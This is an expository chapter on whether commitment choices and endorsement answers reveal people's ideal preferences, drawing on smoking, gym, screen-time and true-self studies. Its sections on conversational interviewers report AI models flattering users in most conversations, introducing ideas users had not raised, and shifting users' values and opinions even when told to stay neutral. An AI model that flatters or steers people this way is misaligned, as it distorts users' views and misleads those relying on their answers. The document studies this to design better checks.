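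*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports an experiment in which smokers on the Philippine island of Mindanao could stake money on their wish to quit. Bank staff asked smokers in the street a few questions, then offered a randomly chosen group a savings account that took at least 50 pesos (about $1) to open. For six months, customers could deposit money but not withdraw it, and the account earned no interest. They then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got all their money back, and those who failed or didn't turn up lost it all to charity.

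The table follows the 781 people who received the offer.

| What they said or did | Share of the 781 |
|---|---|
| Wanted to stop smoking at some point in their lives | 72.5% |
| Said they would quit within six months | 53.7% |
| Wanted to stop now | 17.8% |
| Signed the contract | 11% (83 people) |
| Signed, and passed the test at six months | 4% (29 people) |
| Signed, and passed both that test and a surprise test at 12 months | 2% (14 people) |

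Another randomly chosen group was offered free pocket-sized picture cards showing the harm smoking does, such as a blackened lung. More than 99 percent of people took one. A year later, 40 percent remembered the card and knew where it was, and 6 percent were using it to help them avoid smoking. Taking a free card was about as informative as saying that one should quit.

Offering people a contract helped them quit. At the 12-month test, when nobody still had money at stake, people offered a contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, depending on how the researchers treated people who didn't take the test. Between 9 and 15 percent of the control group passed. Karlan was president of a company offering commitment contracts online, and Zinman sat on its research advisory board, but the random assignment and the surprise test make the result fairly persuasive.

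The 11 percent who signed may not be the only people who meant what they said. The answers people gave when nothing was at stake did help to predict who would sign. Of those who signed, 29 percent had said they wanted to stop now, compared with 16 percent of those who declined. Even so, everything the bank's staff had recorded about people beforehand explained only about 10 percent of the variation in who signed.

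Convenience also mattered a great deal. In the first two rounds, the bank randomly offered some people a weekly visit from a deposit collector, while others had to go to a branch. About 22 percent of those offered visits signed up, compared with 4 percent of the others. The offer probably didn't make people much more likely to want to stop smoking, but the visits saved them a journey, and some may have valued the pressure of having to face the collector each week.

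Some people also signed for reasons that had little to do with cigarettes. About 12 of the 83 had not said they wanted to quit smoking at any point in their lives. One man told Giné and colleagues three years later that he had joined to save for his wife's cancer medicine. He did quit, though he thought he would eventually have quit without the contract.

A researcher who wanted to know in the third month who was serious would have learned more from people's deposits than from their signatures. Nine in ten accounts opened with the minimum deposit, so signing took fairly little money. By six months, the average balance had grown to about 550 pesos, roughly a fifth of a month's income for these customers. Those who went on to pass the test had deposited 1,080 pesos on average, compared with 277 for those who failed. The deposits would have been informative whether they helped people quit or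 people who were already succeeding felt safe depositing more.

### Contracts to go to the gym less

The main objection to using commitment as evidence comes from *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022), an experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 people. The researchers offered contracts under which people would lose money if they missed a target number of visits and gain nothing extra if they met it. Many people accepted, but about half of those who did also accepted a contract that penalised them for going too often.

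Many of these people probably misjudged what the contracts were worth to them, or agreed because they thought the researchers wanted them to. A person could coherently want both a minimum and a maximum, for example to protect a bad knee, but that can't be true of half of them.

Misjudgement alone can produce a lot of demand for a contract. Suppose that a contract to exercise more is worth −$1 to everybody, but that each person's estimate of its value is off by a random amount, equally likely to be anything from $5 too low to $5 too high. Four in ten people will overestimate its value by more than $1 and sign. If the opposite contract, to exercise less, is also worth −$1, four in ten will sign that too. A researcher who offered only the first contract would report that 40 percent of people wanted help to exercise.

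Like the control items in studies of rules, the contracts for fewer visits measure how often people accept an offer that few of them should want. If people sign these contracts almost as often as contracts for more visits, the take-up rate is poor evidence of what they want. Carrera and colleagues also found little connection between signing and other measures of whether people fail to follow their plans. When they made some participants more aware of their own tendency to do this, demand for the contracts fell, although one might expect people who know they have this tendency to want the contracts more.

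Allcott and colleagues give three reasons why the objection is less damaging to their own results. Their participants set limits repeatedly and kept them for 12 weeks, whereas the gym-goers made a single decision about an unfamiliar contract. The amounts people would trade the bonus for, the kind of evidence Carrera and colleagues prefer, implied even larger self-control problems than the limits did. People who set tighter limits also tended to score higher on questions about addiction and to want larger cuts in their screen time.

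The first reason is a good answer to the worry about noise, since people who had set a limit by mistake had weeks to remove it. It is a weaker answer to the worry about pleasing the researchers, because participants knew throughout that the researchers' app was recording their screen time. Allcott and colleagues also didn't offer a tool that made people use Facebook for longer, so we don't know how many would have switched that on too.

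A contract can change behaviour even if signing it is weak evidence of what people wanted beforehand. *Put a Bet on It* (Spika, Wickström Östervall and colleagues, 2023) compared contracts with and without money at stake among 1,629 members of a Stockholm gym. Members offered a contract with their own money at stake went to the gym more often and were more likely to reach their goal. Carrera and colleagues' contracts also increased attendance. A researcher who attaches a cost to an answer is therefore also intervening, and should not treat the resulting behaviour as what people would have done anyway.

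### Why people refuse help that they want

If accepting a lock is imperfect evidence that Ruth disapproves of her habit, refusing one is even weaker evidence that she approves of it.

She may refuse the lock because she sometimes needs the app. Suppose the lock is worth 1 unit to her on an ordinary night, but on one night in five her sister is upset and messages her through the app, and being locked out then leaves her 5 units worse off. On average the lock is worth 0.8 − 1, or −0.2 units a night, so she should refuse it. She would be refusing because the lock blocks messages as well as clips, and she might gladly accept one that blocked only the clips.

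The price may also be more than a person would gain from the limits. Allcott and colleagues calculate that overuse cost the average participant only about 22 cents a day, or $4.62 over three weeks, because people value the time they would cut almost as much as time spent on the alternatives. That is close to the $4.20 that people would give up to keep the limits. By this calculation, someone with an ordinary self-control problem could sensibly refuse to pay $10.

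The expected cost of a deposit contract depends on the signer's chance of failing. Of the 83 Filipino smokers who signed, 54 failed the test at six months and lost their money. Someone who desperately wants to quit but has failed five times may refuse such a contract because she understands how likely she is to lose her deposit.

Others refuse because they think they will manage without help. A smoker who is sure of quitting next month, for example, sees no point in a contract. Participants without limits or a bonus underestimated their use of the six apps by about 6 minutes a day, even though the survey had just reminded them of their recent use and offered a reward for accurate predictions. The smokers' predictions were much less accurate. In the control group, 55.5 percent said they would quit within six months, but in the largest round of the experiment only about 13 percent of those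 tested at six months passed the test.

Overconfidence can also lead people to sign, because those who are sure of passing the test expect to get their money back. Among the smokers who signed, 74 percent had predicted they would quit within six months, compared with 48 percent of those who declined. This may partly explain why Carrera and colleagues saw demand fall when people became more aware of their lapses.

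Finally, people may not know of a suitable commitment device, or may doubt that it would work. Before the phone experiment, only 5 percent of people used an app to limit their screen time. Many of the other 95 percent set binding limits a few weeks later, which suggests that they hadn't necessarily endorsed their habits just because they didn't use an app.

### Reading a take-up rate

The 89 percent figure still circulates. In June 2026, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital addiction* (2026) presented the experiment again for policymakers. A shorter version, The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026), points out that people used the limits without being required or paid to. That is true, but the behaviour dates from 2020, and TikTok was not among the six apps. The figure also comes from a free tool that had a guided set-up and that most people had a way around. The 11 percent in the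 Philippines comes from a contract under which most people who signed lost their money. The difference between the two figures therefore can't show that people are more unhappy with their phones than with their cigarettes.

Someone who plans to use commitment as evidence, or has to judge a study that did, can take several precautions:

- **Offer the opposite commitment as well.** Ruth's app could offer some users a lock at eleven and others a feature that keeps the clips playing until midnight. If 40 percent accept the lock and 30 percent the other feature, the designers shouldn't report that 40 percent of users want to stop at eleven.
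- **Compare take-up only at the same cost and convenience.** A lock that takes one tap to set up and a lock that takes ten minutes will attract different numbers of people with the same wishes. If the app switches the lock on by default, leaving it on is hardly an answer at all.
- **Ask for an amount.** If Ruth would give up $5 of her subscription discount to keep the lock, and another user would give it up for nothing, the difference is informative in a way that two acceptances are not. Researchers need to carry out some of the choices for real.
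- **Give more weight to keeping a commitment than to making one.** Users should be able to cancel the lock, preferably with effect from the next day so that they don't decide at midnight. If Ruth still has it after six weeks of free chances to remove it, a moment's confusion can't be the reason.
- **Ask people who refuse why they refused.** "I'm happy with how I spend my evenings" is an endorsement. "I might need my phone", "I can do it myself" and "It costs too much" are not.

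The designers should also record each person's original answer alongside their decision about the lock. If Ruth says she wants to choose the novel over the clips and keeps the lock for six weeks, there are good grounds for the app to help her stop watching. If she says the same but refuses the lock because of her sister, her refusal doesn't weaken her original answer, and it shows the designers that they need a better lock. A user who says he is content with his evenings and then accepts the lock is more puzzling. He may have been embarrassed to admit to a problem, or he may accept whatever his phone suggests, so the app should ask him again before removing clips from his feed.

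## Choosing when to ask, and asking through conversation

Ruth will probably accept the lock if her app offers it at lunchtime, but she may well refuse it at eleven, with a clip half finished. Timing affects answers to endorsement questions even when the answers have no consequences, so whoever picks the moment also influences the reply. Kanwal and Tran define reflective endorsement as how far a person would support the way things went, judged by the preferences they have at the end. The verdict therefore depends on which moment counts as the end, a difficulty that Thaler and Sunstein's test shares.

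### Before, during and after

At lunchtime, Ruth can weigh the whole evening against the next morning while no clip is playing. Her answer is a good record of her plans, so the app should use it for anything she has to set up in advance. But she may be assuming she'll be fresh at eleven o'clock, when she will have just marked thirty essays. The app can reduce this error by describing the evening she is likely to have: "It's eleven, you've finished your marking and you're tired. Would you want your wish for clips to win?"

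At eleven at night, she knows how tired she is and what the clips are doing for her. If they help her unwind after a parents' evening, she can best explain that then. But that is also when the next clip tempts her most, and when she is most likely to give whichever answer gets rid of the question.

Some answers are more informative than others because we know roughly how the time of day influences what she wants. "I'm happy watching" is weak evidence at eleven, since temptation alone could produce it, but much stronger at lunchtime. "I'd rather be reading" is stronger evidence at eleven, when she says it despite wanting to watch, than at lunchtime, when it is easy to say.

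By the next morning, Ruth knows how she slept and whether the clips were any good. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), a paper on collecting people's feedback about language models, argues for this kind of delay. Immediate judgements tend to rest on what is easy to notice, such as how fluent an answer is, while later ones can reflect what happened when people acted on the answer. But after a delay, Ruth may judge the outcome instead of the preference, as with regret, and may make up reasons for what she did.

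*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) shows how easily people make up reasons. Fifty people compared pairs of AI-written answers online and picked the better one in each pair. Four times per person, the next page presented the rejected answer as the one they had selected and asked them to justify their choice. They noticed only 9 percent of these swaps. One person chose an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus, then praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

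These people had no stake in the texts and couldn't see the two answers side by side. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps in answers about their own moral and political attitudes. Ruth would surely object if the app told her she had spent the night reading. She might not object if it reported forty minutes of quarrel clips that had played by themselves while she was on the phone, and might even explain why she had wanted them. Wu also cites evidence that such swaps change later choices and voting intentions, so a faulty log could leave her with a new preference as well as a false explanation. It is safer to ask what she remembers before showing her the log.

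### Prompts inside the feed

The practical reason to ask people during the choice is that they forget to answer at any other time. Barua and colleagues designed Compass, their extension for YouTube Shorts, around this problem. Users write down topics they want to see more of or avoid, and the extension prompts them as they watch. If someone watches several video-game clips and dislikes one, it suggests adding video games to the list of things to avoid. If it can't tell whether a clip fits a stated preference, it prompts the user to say. It also periodically summarises what the person has been watching.

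The researchers gave eight people this version and seven a simpler one, in which users had to go to a separate page to change their preferences. Most were aged 18 to 24, and the researchers found them through personal connections and word of mouth. Over ten days, each person used the extension for up to five half-hour sessions. Those with the full version refined their preferences 11.50 times on average (92 in total), compared with 0.14 times (one in total) for those with the simpler version. They made 73 of the 92 refinements without leaving the feed. Both groups had created about the same number of preferences, so those with the simpler version hadn't lacked interest at the start, but one of them forgot that the extension existed.

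The count shows that people respond to prompts, but it doesn't show that the eleventh refinement is closer to their ideal preferences than the first. The share of prompts that users rejected fell by about 3 percentage points a session. Barua and colleagues take this as a sign that the suggestions became more accurate, though people may also have got used to saying yes. The prompts also drew attention to whatever was on the screen. People mostly asked for particular topics and seldom mentioned variety, pace or compulsive use. If Ruth were prompted in the middle of her feed, she might ask for more cookery and fewer quarrels without saying that she would rather be reading.

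Compass also changed the feed. When fewer than 6 percent of someone's recent videos matched a topic they wanted, it searched for matching videos, then played and liked them in a background tab to steer YouTube's recommendations. It did this 21.5 times per user on average, compared with 5.9 for the simpler version, and it inserted another 107 videos directly. This explains why wanted videos made up 49.3 percent of the feed with the full version and 20.3 percent with the simpler one.

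It also explains most of the difference in viewing time, so that difference doesn't show that the other videos had become less tempting. Going by the group averages, people using the full version watched a wanted video for about 1.5 times as long as any other video, while people using the simpler version watched both for about the same time. That is mildly encouraging, but the inserted videos may just have been longer or better, and only eight people saw them. The groups didn't differ significantly on videos they wanted to avoid, but both versions hid those videos, so that comparison doesn't test temptation either. A better test would keep the prompts and leave the feed unchanged.

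People with the full version did feel more in control of their feeds. They also gave higher ratings for time well spent, but that difference was not statistically significant.

### Asking the same person again

Answers can be very stable over a few minutes. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on conversations with AI. Participants in the control group rated whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, recorded their views aloud, and then gave the rating again. The two ratings correlated at 0.94.

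People change their answers more over days. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as years on the waiting list, number of child dependents and past drinking. People judged 60 pairs in each of three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the layout rearranged so that people wouldn't recognise them. People departed from their own most common answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent on pairs where seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

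A researcher who repeats a question only once should expect a higher rate of disagreement than those figures. Someone who sees the same pair of patients ten times and chooses the same one eight times counts as 20 percent unstable. But two of those ten answers picked at random would disagree 36 percent of the time (in 16 of the 45 possible combinations).

Keswani and colleagues also wanted to know whether people were answering carelessly or changing their minds. They fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session to estimate how much weight the person gave each feature. People with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. These people may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers should count for more, or they may have been tired, in which case their earlier ones should. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers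 can't settle this from choices alone and also need people's reasons.

Another 153 people were unstable both in their answers and in the weights they gave to features. Models trained to predict each person's choices had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most stable one. In three of four tests, the error rate also rose as the training answers got older. If Ruth is like these people, an app that asks her once in September shouldn't still rely on her answer in spring.

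None of these questions was about whether people endorsed a preference they acted on. But in the kidney study, people's answers were least stable on the choices they found hardest. Someone whose behaviour conflicts with what she endorses is likely to find the endorsement question hard, so her answers may well be less stable than most.

*PRISM-X* (2026) reports a much more reassuring figure. About 22 months after 530 people had described in their own words how an AI model should behave, the researchers showed them their descriptions again, and 92 percent agreed that these still represented their preferences. This was an easy test, because people only had to approve an answer in front of them, and most of Wu's participants approved answers they had never chosen. To measure stability, the researchers would have had to collect a new description before showing the old one. Showing people their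 old answers is still useful for checking permission. If Ruth rereads last year's rule and still supports it, the app can keep following it, even if she would write a different one today.

A researcher can separate noise from changes of mind by repeating a question within one session and again a month later. If 10 percent of answers differ within the session and 25 percent differ after a month, changes of mind could account for roughly the extra 15 points.

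### An interviewer that builds a model of the person

A survey can't ask Ruth what she meant, but a conversation can give her a chance to explain. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, had a language model lead people through a discussion of what they value, then turned each discussion into a personal reward model. A reward model scores an AI system's behaviour so that training can encourage the behaviour that scores well. Their system works like this:

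1. The person names a value, such as respectfulness, and looks at a few varied examples of an AI agent's behaviour. They say whether each example is respectful and explain why.
2. The language model guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others. The person explains why each one does or doesn't matter.
3. If this has changed the person's view, they go back and judge the examples again.
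4. The system finds the new example it is least sure about and asks the person to judge it. Its uncertainty is 1 minus the difference between the probabilities it gives to the two labels, so an example with a 55 percent chance of being respectful and a 45 percent chance of being disrespectful scores 0.9.
5. A language model receives the whole conversation and uses it to label new examples as the person would.

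In the first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo watched agents gather apples and rubbish on a small grid. Each agent owned one of four orchards, and people judged whether the blue agent behaved respectfully. In the second, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should endanger in an unavoidable accident. The conversations lasted 16 to 18 minutes on average. Everyone then labelled 50 examples, which the researchers used to train and test the methods below. Accuracy in the first study is averaged across respectful and disrespectful examples, so guessing would score 50 percent.

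| Method | Respectful agents | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the reflective conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Language model with judged and explained examples only | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network trained on the person's own labels | 59% | 79% |
| Neural network trained on everybody's labels | 48% | 77% |

The neural networks learned from 30 labelled examples per person, while the conversations covered only four examples in the first study and six in the second. The conversation was most useful when people disagreed and labels were scarce. Only one pair of people in the first study judged respect by the same features, which explains why a network trained on everybody's labels did no better than guessing. People agreed more about the car, and 30 plain labels predicted their judgments better than a conversation did. The gain from reflection is also less certain in that study,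 where the confidence interval for the 12-point advantage runs from 4 to 27 points.

The results are harder to interpret because people labelled the test examples after the conversation. Suppose the model asks whether a respectful agent would clear up rubbish before picking apples, and someone who had never considered this agrees. They will then label the test examples partly by that feature. The reward model will predict their labels better because it has the conversation, even though they adopted that part of their definition during that conversation.

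Something like this happened. Blair and colleagues report that the system's suggestions "actively shaped" people's definitions of respect, and a third of the participants went back to judge the examples again. The researchers regard this as a benefit of reflection, and they say the method also worked better for people whose opinions were fixed. If so, the conversation also helps people express views they already have. If half the participants labeled the test examples before the conversation, researchers could measure how much of the gain comes from shaping people's views and how much from helping people express them.

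### Finding a preference or supplying one

Suppose Ruth tells an interviewer that clips relax her but a good novel stays with her for weeks. If the interviewer asks which of those matters more on a school night, it helps her weigh two things she has said. If it replies, "It sounds as though you feel guilty about the clips," and she goes along with it, the guilt may have come from the interviewer. If people construct preferences when asked, there is no sharp line between these two responses, but the second still introduces an idea that Ruth hadn't mentioned.

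Telling an interviewer to be neutral doesn't solve the problem. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 American adults advised people facing three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. After each dilemma, the participants filled in a questionnaire about their own values. For the second dilemma, 150 of them first discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The researchers had told the models not to recommend anything or argue for any value.

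Those who had the conversation then gave more weight to personal values, mainly success and status, relative to social ones such as tradition and concern for others. The difference between them and the people who read the summary was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. It had almost disappeared after the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI. People's opinions of the AI didn't predict whose values had shifted, so asking users whether an interviewer seemed fair wouldn't have revealed the effect.

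The conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading the summary, and the extra thinking time may explain part of the shift. People's advice shared more words and ideas with their own conversation than with someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. This is some evidence that the models supplied some of those words and ideas, but a model often repeats what a person has just said, so some may have been the person's own.

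Frantzi and colleagues found a similar effect in spoken conversations lasting about ten minutes. Their 616 British participants rated feminism on an 11-point scale before and after. When the AI had no assigned position, participants moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough", compared with the control group. When the AI was told to hold that position, participants moved 0.96 points towards it, and when it held the opposite position, they moved 0.38 points the other way. The study tested GPT-4o, which is no longer in service, on only one topic, so the size and direction of the shift may not carry over to other interviewers.

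Flattery doesn't seem to have caused the shift in opinions. The AI flattered people or avoided challenging them in 98 percent of the conversations where it had no assigned position, but across all the conversations this behavior was unrelated to how far opinions moved. People did feel more strongly that the AI agreed with them when it behaved this way. So if Ruth finds an interviewer sympathetic, she would have trouble telling whether it is steering her or leaving her views alone.

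### Checks on a conversational interviewer

The easiest precaution is to ask the endorsement question before the conversation starts. If Ruth says beforehand that she is content with her clips and says afterwards that she isn't, the designers at least know that something changed. Without the first answer, they would record the second as her view all along.

They should also read some transcripts. Frantzi and colleagues list several techniques to look for, including praise for the user's insight, questions that assume their answer, and restatements that alter the user's point. Even when it had no position to defend, their AI introduced facts or examples that the user hadn't mentioned in 73 percent of conversations. Restatements are a particular risk given Wu's results, because Ruth may accept an inaccurate summary of her views and then defend it. She should therefore write the final summary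 herself.

Neutral wording needs testing too, since small changes to an interviewer's instructions can have large effects. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, cites evidence that instructions dramatically change how they behave and what they ask. One test is to give some users fixed follow-up questions and others questions tailored to their answers. In a version described in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), participants answered the fixed follow-ups after making their decisions, so the questions couldn't influence those decisions. Another option, borrowed from *DeliberationBench* (2026), is to have a control group chat with the AI about travel. This controls for the effects of talking to an AI at all, but not for the effects of thinking about one's evenings.

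Using several interviewers can expose the influence of any one of them, but only if they differ in relevant ways. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, all three companies' models moved people in the same direction, so agreement among them would have looked like confirmation. Giving the interviewers opposite leanings would reveal more. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports that chatbots leaning towards either moral rules or the best overall consequences each strengthened their own leaning in people. Ruth's designers could randomly assign users to an interviewer that favours novels or one that favours clips. If the two groups end up with very different answers, many of those answers are coming from the interviewers. A third group, given a human interviewer or a plain questionnaire, would be a useful comparison.

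Finally, the designers can wait and ask again without the interviewer. Rahman and colleagues recommend a delay for this reason, and in their study the shift faded after a single further task. If Ruth's new wish to read has gone a week later, the app shouldn't rearrange her evenings around it. If she still has it, that is better evidence, but it doesn't prove the wish was hers to begin with. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which five-minute chats with a chatbot designed to change people's moral judgements had effects that lasted two weeks.

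A wish that came from a conversation can still have value, since people often pick up good ideas from friends. The app could show Ruth which suggestions came from the interviewer and ask whether she still agrees with them. If she says the remark about guilt was never true but she does want to be fresher for her pupils, the designers can drop the first reason and keep the second.

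## Spotting answers that report pressure instead of ideals

Daniel, a hypothetical man, is attracted to men and belongs to a church that teaches that sex between men is a sin. He wishes he didn't feel the attraction, and he doesn't want it to decide how he lives. His answer to an endorsement question has the same form as the answer of Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who wishes he didn't want the drug and doesn't want that desire to decide what he does.

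Many people would trust the addict's answer and doubt Daniel's. They would suspect that nothing is wrong with his attraction and that he wishes it away because he has heard for years that God and his family would reject him for it. If they are right, his desire is better evidence of his ideal preference than his answer is, and a system that acted on his answer would be acting on shame that other people taught him. But an analyst who dismisses the answer may be dismissing a faith that Daniel has thought about harder than anything else. Frankfurt's scheme doesn't help, because it covers only which desire a person wants to be moved by.

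Practical Ethics' *What is my “true self”?* discusses a real person in Daniel's position, Mark Pierpont, an evangelical preacher who encouraged gay people to seek a "cure" while fighting his own attraction to men. The usual advice to look within and be true to oneself doesn't much help someone who finds both the attraction and the faith there. The Dish's *The True Self* (2011) quotes the commentator Noah Millman, who thought Pierpont himself would say his real self was the one in conflict. In Millman's view, the desires and the repression both came from Pierpont, not from the devil or society.

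### Observers find their own values in other people

Most observers pick a side, and psychologists have studied how. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) ran three studies of what people count as someone's "true self", and the third used a case much like Daniel's. As Knobe describes it in *Experimental Philosophy and the Notion of the Self*, some participants read about Mark, an evangelical Christian who preaches that homosexuality is a sin but is attracted to men. Others read about a secular humanist, also called Mark, who teaches that there is nothing wrong with being gay but feels disgust towards gay people. Each participant said whether Mark's belief was part of his true self.

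Liberals tended to say that the humanist's belief was part of his true self and the evangelical's was not, while conservatives tended to say the reverse. People who identify the true self with considered beliefs should have counted both beliefs as part of it, and people who identify it with feelings should have counted neither. According to Knobe, conservatives thought the humanist had picked up his tolerance from a politically correct culture, and liberals thought the evangelical's belief was covering up who he really was. Each side treated the part it disliked as something added from outside. An analyst who suspects that Daniel's answer is "only social pressure" may therefore be relying on their own values as much as on facts about Daniel.

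The first study asked 130 people about changes of character, such as a neglectful father becoming loving. Participants could attribute each change to the person's true self, to a "surface self" made up of things learned from society or others, or to neither. Whether the change was good, bad or neutral accounted for 39 percent of the variation in their answers, leaving aside stable differences between participants. The second study asked 201 people about changes towards liberal or conservative values. The match between a participant's politics and the direction of the change had a much smaller effect, about 4 percent.

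Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, ran a preregistered replication of these two studies with 803 Americans. Participants attributed 68 percent of good changes to the true self, compared with 54 percent of bad changes and 37 percent of neutral ones. The effect explained 20 percent of the variation, less than in the original. The example nearest to the unwilling addict was about alcoholism. In that example, 65 percent of participants attributed a change for the better to the true self, compared with 35 percent for a change for the worse. Sixty percent attributed the change for the worse to the surface self, and so to society or other people.

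The political effect accounted for 35 percent of the variation, far more than in the original study. The table gives average agreement, on a nine-point scale, that a change came from something deep within the person.

| Observers | Change towards liberal values | Change towards conservative values |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

American politics may have become more divisive between the two studies, and Lee and Feldman also changed the response scale, so the increase is hard to interpret. They did not repeat the study about Mark, partly because it involved religion, so the result closest to Daniel's case has less support than the other two. The effect is also only a tendency, because participants attributed more than half of the bad changes to the true self.

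*Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) reports a more direct test of whether observers pay attention to what a person endorses. In the experiment, 54 students read one of two stories about a man called Jim. In one, Jim believes in racial equality but feels a pull towards discrimination. In the other, he believes in advancing his own race but feels a pull towards equality. In both, he sometimes gives in, and he wishes he could stop feeling the pull. The students rated whether Jim valued what he was drawn to, from 1 (strongly agree) to 9 (strongly disagree). The average was 4.41 when the pull was towards equality and 6.63 when it was towards discrimination. Ratings of whether the pull came from his true self differed similarly (4.07 and 5.63). Although Jim rejected his urge equally clearly in both stories, the students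 were more inclined to say he valued it when they were judging the pull towards equality.

Choosing a more cynical analyst, or one from another country, probably wouldn't help. In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes and Three Interdependent Cultures*, De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues found the same tendency to see the true self as good among Americans with a low opinion of humanity and among people in Russia, Singapore and Colombia. Analysts from different cultures may disagree about what is good, but each is likely to believe that the respondent's true self wants what the analyst considers good.

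### Are second-order desires beside the point?

Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, argues that philosophers have misunderstood why the addict's case seems so clear. In his version, Sandra craves heroin and wishes she didn't, and many people feel that the craving is not part of her true self. In the reversed case, Sandra has a visceral aversion to heroin, but her friends all use it, and she wishes she could lose the aversion and fit in. If a feeling falls outside the true self because the person rejects it, Sandra's aversion should seem to fall outside hers. But Knobe thinks people will tend to see it as part of her true self, because it draws her towards something good.

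A third case is meant to be morally neutral. Sandra, a student, stays up at night reading about one subject, but on reflection she always concludes that she should be studying another, and she wants to stop wanting the first. Knobe says that most people faced with cases like this think the desire she rejects comes from her true self, but he gives no figures, so the size of the majority is unclear. He suggests that philosophers might have gone wrong because the desires people reject are usually bad, which makes it easy to mistake the effect of badness for the effect of rejection.

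Knobe's argument is about how people ordinarily think of the true self, and it leaves open whether second-order desires are evidence of an ideal preference. If an ideal preference is what someone desires to desire under Lewis's conditions, then Sandra's second-order desires matter whatever observers feel about them. But Knobe does weaken a common reason for trusting endorsement answers. The addict's answer may seem to show who he really is only because we already disapprove of heroin.

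Most elicitations are about things more like the two subjects than like heroin. A designer who finds it obvious that the novel-reading Ruth is the real Ruth may think so only because they value novels.

Respondents show the same tendency when they think about themselves. On a scale from 0 to 100, Lee and Feldman's participants rated their own true selves 82.8 for being morally good and 15.0 for being morally bad. A question such as "Is this the real you?" will therefore tend to collect people's opinions of what is good, which may be the opinions of whoever taught them. Questions are better worded without "deep down" or "true self".

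#### What an analyst can do about it

An analyst can decide what would justify discounting an answer before reading any answers. For example, the analyst could discount an answer if the only reason given is fear of rejection. Discounting an answer because the respondent wants to be rid of something harmless is different, because it relies on the analyst's view of what is harmless.

The next step is to test the rule on a case with the values reversed. Someone who would discount Daniel's answer because he learned it from his congregation should also discount the humanist's wish to be rid of his disgust, if he learned that from his friends. If this seems absurd, the real reason for discounting Daniel's answer is probably a belief that tolerance is right and condemnation is wrong. That may be a good reason to refuse to help Daniel suppress his attraction, but the analyst should present it as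 a moral judgement, not as a discovery about Daniel.

Two people with opposed politics can also classify the same answers independently. If they disagree mainly about answers on sex and religion, a single analyst's classification of those answers is weak evidence. The two could work from summaries that hide what the person wants, such as "I want X, my family would cut me off for it, and I've wished it away since I was twelve." But the hidden detail may be important. For example, heroin can kill people whether or not anyone disapproves of it, and an account like Railton's, which asks what a fully informed person would want, has to consider that.

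### When a threat shapes the wish

People sometimes say they want things they don't because they fear disapproval, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. For example, a dinner guest who finds the food bland may tell the host it is delicious. The guest knows he is lying and would tell the truth on an anonymous form.

The idea of preference inversion is more troubling, because it implies that a person under enough pressure may lose the ability to tell the truth even in private. The argument begins with threats that punish people for having a desire, whether or not they act on it. Primatologists have seen subordinate male chimpanzees hide their erections behind a hand when a dominant male appeared. People can also hide a desire briefly, but over many years it may be easier to stop recognising it as their own. The desire then leads them to sincerely profess its opposite,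 because having it made them a target of the threats.

On this view, Daniel regards the condemning voice as himself and the attraction as an intruder. Asking him which side he is on would only show how well the threats had worked. The argument could also explain why strict codes survive although so many people break them. People who constantly fail feel guilty, and producing that guilt may be part of the code's purpose. The code also forbids things that really are harmful, so people credit it with kindness and honesty they would have had anyway.

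One proposed way to tell inversion from ordinary self-restraint is to see how easily we can explain to someone that the restraint serves their own interests. We can explain to a thief how a rule against stealing serves his longer-term interests, but it is much harder to explain to someone how regarding all sexual desire as bad serves theirs.

Critics have replied that none of this is needed to explain why people act against their professed beliefs about sex and regret it. Sex is complicated, and even well-meaning parents and teachers will leave some young people confused and ashamed. Another objection is that the argument assumes its conclusion. If we assume that sex is good and that campaigns against premarital sex are attacks on the people they address, the wish to abstain looks like the product of coercion. Someone with a different view of sex would disagree about which preference had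 been inverted.

The argument also fits Daniel less well than it first appears to. Its measure of a person's interests is based partly on reproduction and what could compensate an animal for giving it up. That standard gives no particular support to a man's attraction to men. The argument's defenders would need to appeal to something else, such as love or companionship, and a believer could appeal to his relationship with God in the same way.

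A bigger difficulty is that the theory can explain away any answer. If Daniel says that his faith is his own, an analyst can reply that a coerced man would say the same. Preference inversion is useful only if it leads to a prediction that could fail, such as that his wish will fade once the threat is gone.

#### Preferences that adapt to deprivation

Daniel still has the desire that he disowns, so an analyst can see a conflict. An older problem concerns people whose desires have adapted to what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster called these adaptive preferences in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, whose title refers to the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A woman whose family never let her study may not want to study, and may be content not to want to. Her behaviour, desires and answer to an endorsement question all agree, so comparing them wouldn't reveal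 the adaptation.

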